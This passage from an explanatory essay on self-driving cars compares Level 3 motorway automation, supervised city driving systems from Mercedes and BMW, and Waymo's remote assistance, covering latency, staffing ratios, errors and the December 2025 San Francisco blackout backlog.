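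### Level 3 on the motorway, Level 2 in the city

Despite these objections, several large carmakers plan to sell Level 3. Ford intends to introduce it in 2028 on affordable electric cars, for use under defined motorway conditions with a driver who retakes control when prompted. Ta Nea's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026) reports that General Motors plans to offer it on the Cadillac Escalade IQ by 2028, for use on 600,000 miles of mapped motorway, and that Honda is developing it for its 0 Series, with mass production after 2027.

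Volkswagen announced in October 2026 that it had a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in the Chinese city of Hefei and had begun testing. It aims to have the technology ready in China in 2027. The permit doesn't allow Volkswagen to sell the cars, and the company hasn't disclosed which roads they may use (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The permit is therefore not yet evidence that Level 3 works in city traffic.

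Motorway Level 3 comes closest to the proposal, because the automation handles the easy road and returns control, with plenty of notice, before the city begins. But the handover depends on the type of road, so the driver also has to drive on empty avenues that the automation could easily handle.

The supervised systems of Tesla, Mercedes and BMW do something quite different.

| | On the motorway | In the city |
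|---|---|---|
| Motorway Level 3 | Car drives, and the driver may look away until alerted | Driver drives |
| Supervised Level 2 | Car drives, and the driver watches | Car drives, and the driver watches |
| 2023 proposal | Car drives | Car drives when it is easy, and the driver when it is hard |
| Driverless taxi | Car drives | Car drives, and remote staff can advise it |

Mercedes announced on 20 November 2026 that it had German approval for MB.Drive Assist Pro, which follows a route from motorways into city streets while the driver stays responsible. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*, selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich would get it in late 2026, and the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027.

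Bierenkoven, a journalist, has tried the same system in a situation very like the one in the narrow street. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes his 45-minute loop through San Francisco with a company engineer in the passenger seat. The car met a double-parked truck with traffic coming the other way and got past much as he would have. He had to step in at a junction with four-way stop signs and a construction zone. On a street with parked cars on both sides, he thought the car was too close to the oncoming lane, so he nudged the wheel, and the car moved over and stayed there.

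The demonstration shows that a supervised car can sometimes handle the kind of obstacle for which the proposal would call a human, and still need the human for something else. But it was a single demonstration organised by the manufacturer, so it can't show how often the car would succeed. The engineers also told Bierenkoven that they had made the car more assertive at junctions so that drivers wouldn't feel it was stuck. This is again the remedy of imitating human drivers, and it raises the same question of which human habits a manufacturer should copy.

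BMW's city assistant, which uses an accelerator press, is due in Germany in 2027, according to *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026). Chilton writes that if the driver gets distracted, the car reverts fully to her control. Taken literally, this would return control at a dangerous moment, just after the camera has found her looking elsewhere. A safer design would warn her, then slow the car while the automation keeps steering.

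These products are already on sale and collect data from city streets, which addresses the complaint about cost and part of the complaint about innovation. Google's original worry, that drivers stop watching the road, still applies to them.

### The person in the control room

Waymo took the driver out of the car but kept people available to help. In remote assistance, staff send advice or decisions to a driverless car when its software has low confidence about how to proceed, and the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a mobile network.

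A remote driver depends on the connection at every moment. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that data typically took about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and its American staff, and about 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. For a driver abroad, receiving an image and sending back a steering command would take about half a second, plus the driver's reaction time. A car at 30 km/h covers about 4 metres in that half-second alone. The delay matters much less with remote assistance, because the car itself brakes for a cyclist.

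Waymo described the process in 2024, and on the narrow street it would work as follows. A driverless taxi stops behind the delivery van and can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue. It sends a request to a worker, who sees the view from its cameras and what the software has detected. She answers that the van is parked. She can also mark the lane as closed or propose a path around the van. The car checks her suggestion against its sensor data, waits for a gap and pulls out. If a cyclist swings into its way, it brakes without sending another request. If the van drives off before she answers, the car continues. Waymo says that its cars resolve most such situations without help.

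Waymo's practice is much like the Ulm design, except that a trained worker answers instead of the passenger. It has a clear advantage over a takeover request because the worker is awake and on duty. But she has even less "contextual awareness" than the napping commuter, since she has never seen the street. The system can still work because the car stands still, or drives on safely, while she looks. Waymo's practice therefore counts against returning the steering of a moving car to a human, but it supports stopping first and asking a human for a decision.

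### How many people it takes

In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any one time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. The ratio shows that nobody is watching each car continuously, but not how often the cars send requests for help.

Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. It also said that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that staff answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. A three-second delay is short when a car is waiting behind a van, but far too long when a cyclist has just pulled out. The figures are Cruise's own, and it released them while critics were accusing it of hiding how much its cars relied on people.

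Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell. Checking the worker's advice against the car's sensors is supposed to catch such errors, but it did not catch this one.

A bigger weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a worker a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.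 Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

The staffing figures help to explain how this can happen. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so that 70 workers can answer 8,400 an hour. If each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour, the workers are busy for only about a third of their time. If the lights then fail in one city and the 800 cars there each request help ten times an hour, the total, with 2,200 requests from elsewhere, rises to 10,200. The queue grows by 1,800 every hour until the power returns or the cars stop requesting help. All these figures except the fleet size and the number of workers are invented, but any company that saves money by sharing a few workers among many cars depends on the cars needing help at different times.

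Cars with a driver on board don't have this problem, because each has its own human. In a power cut, the driver could confirm within a few seconds of looking up that the traffic lights were out and the junction was clear. Average crash rates hardly reflect this advantage of the cooperative design, because blackouts, floods and evacuations are rare.

### Can a remote worker replace the driver's judgement?

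Remote assistance makes little use of people's skill at anticipating what other road users will do. A remote worker can recognise that a van is parked, that a road is closed or that a police officer is waving the car through, but these are mostly problems of perception and rules. It is harder for her to judge whether an oncoming driver will wait, because that may change before her answer reaches the car. She also can't return the driver's wave, even if she sees it on the video.

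The software has to do most of the negotiating with other drivers by itself, by edging forward, watching how the other driver reacts and stopping if they keep coming. Waymo's low crash rates suggest that software can do this safely, to the extent that they cover such encounters, but a human driver might still get through sooner.

A car could technically use help from both a passenger and remote staff. A driverless taxi with a willing adult on board could ask her whether a van ahead is parked, and turn to remote staff if she doesn't answer. The company would have to consider that she may be drunk, in a hurry or wrong, and it couldn't train her as it trains its own workers. A safe version would let her answer questions about the scene but leave the software to decide whether to pull out. The 2023 proposal would give her more control than that.
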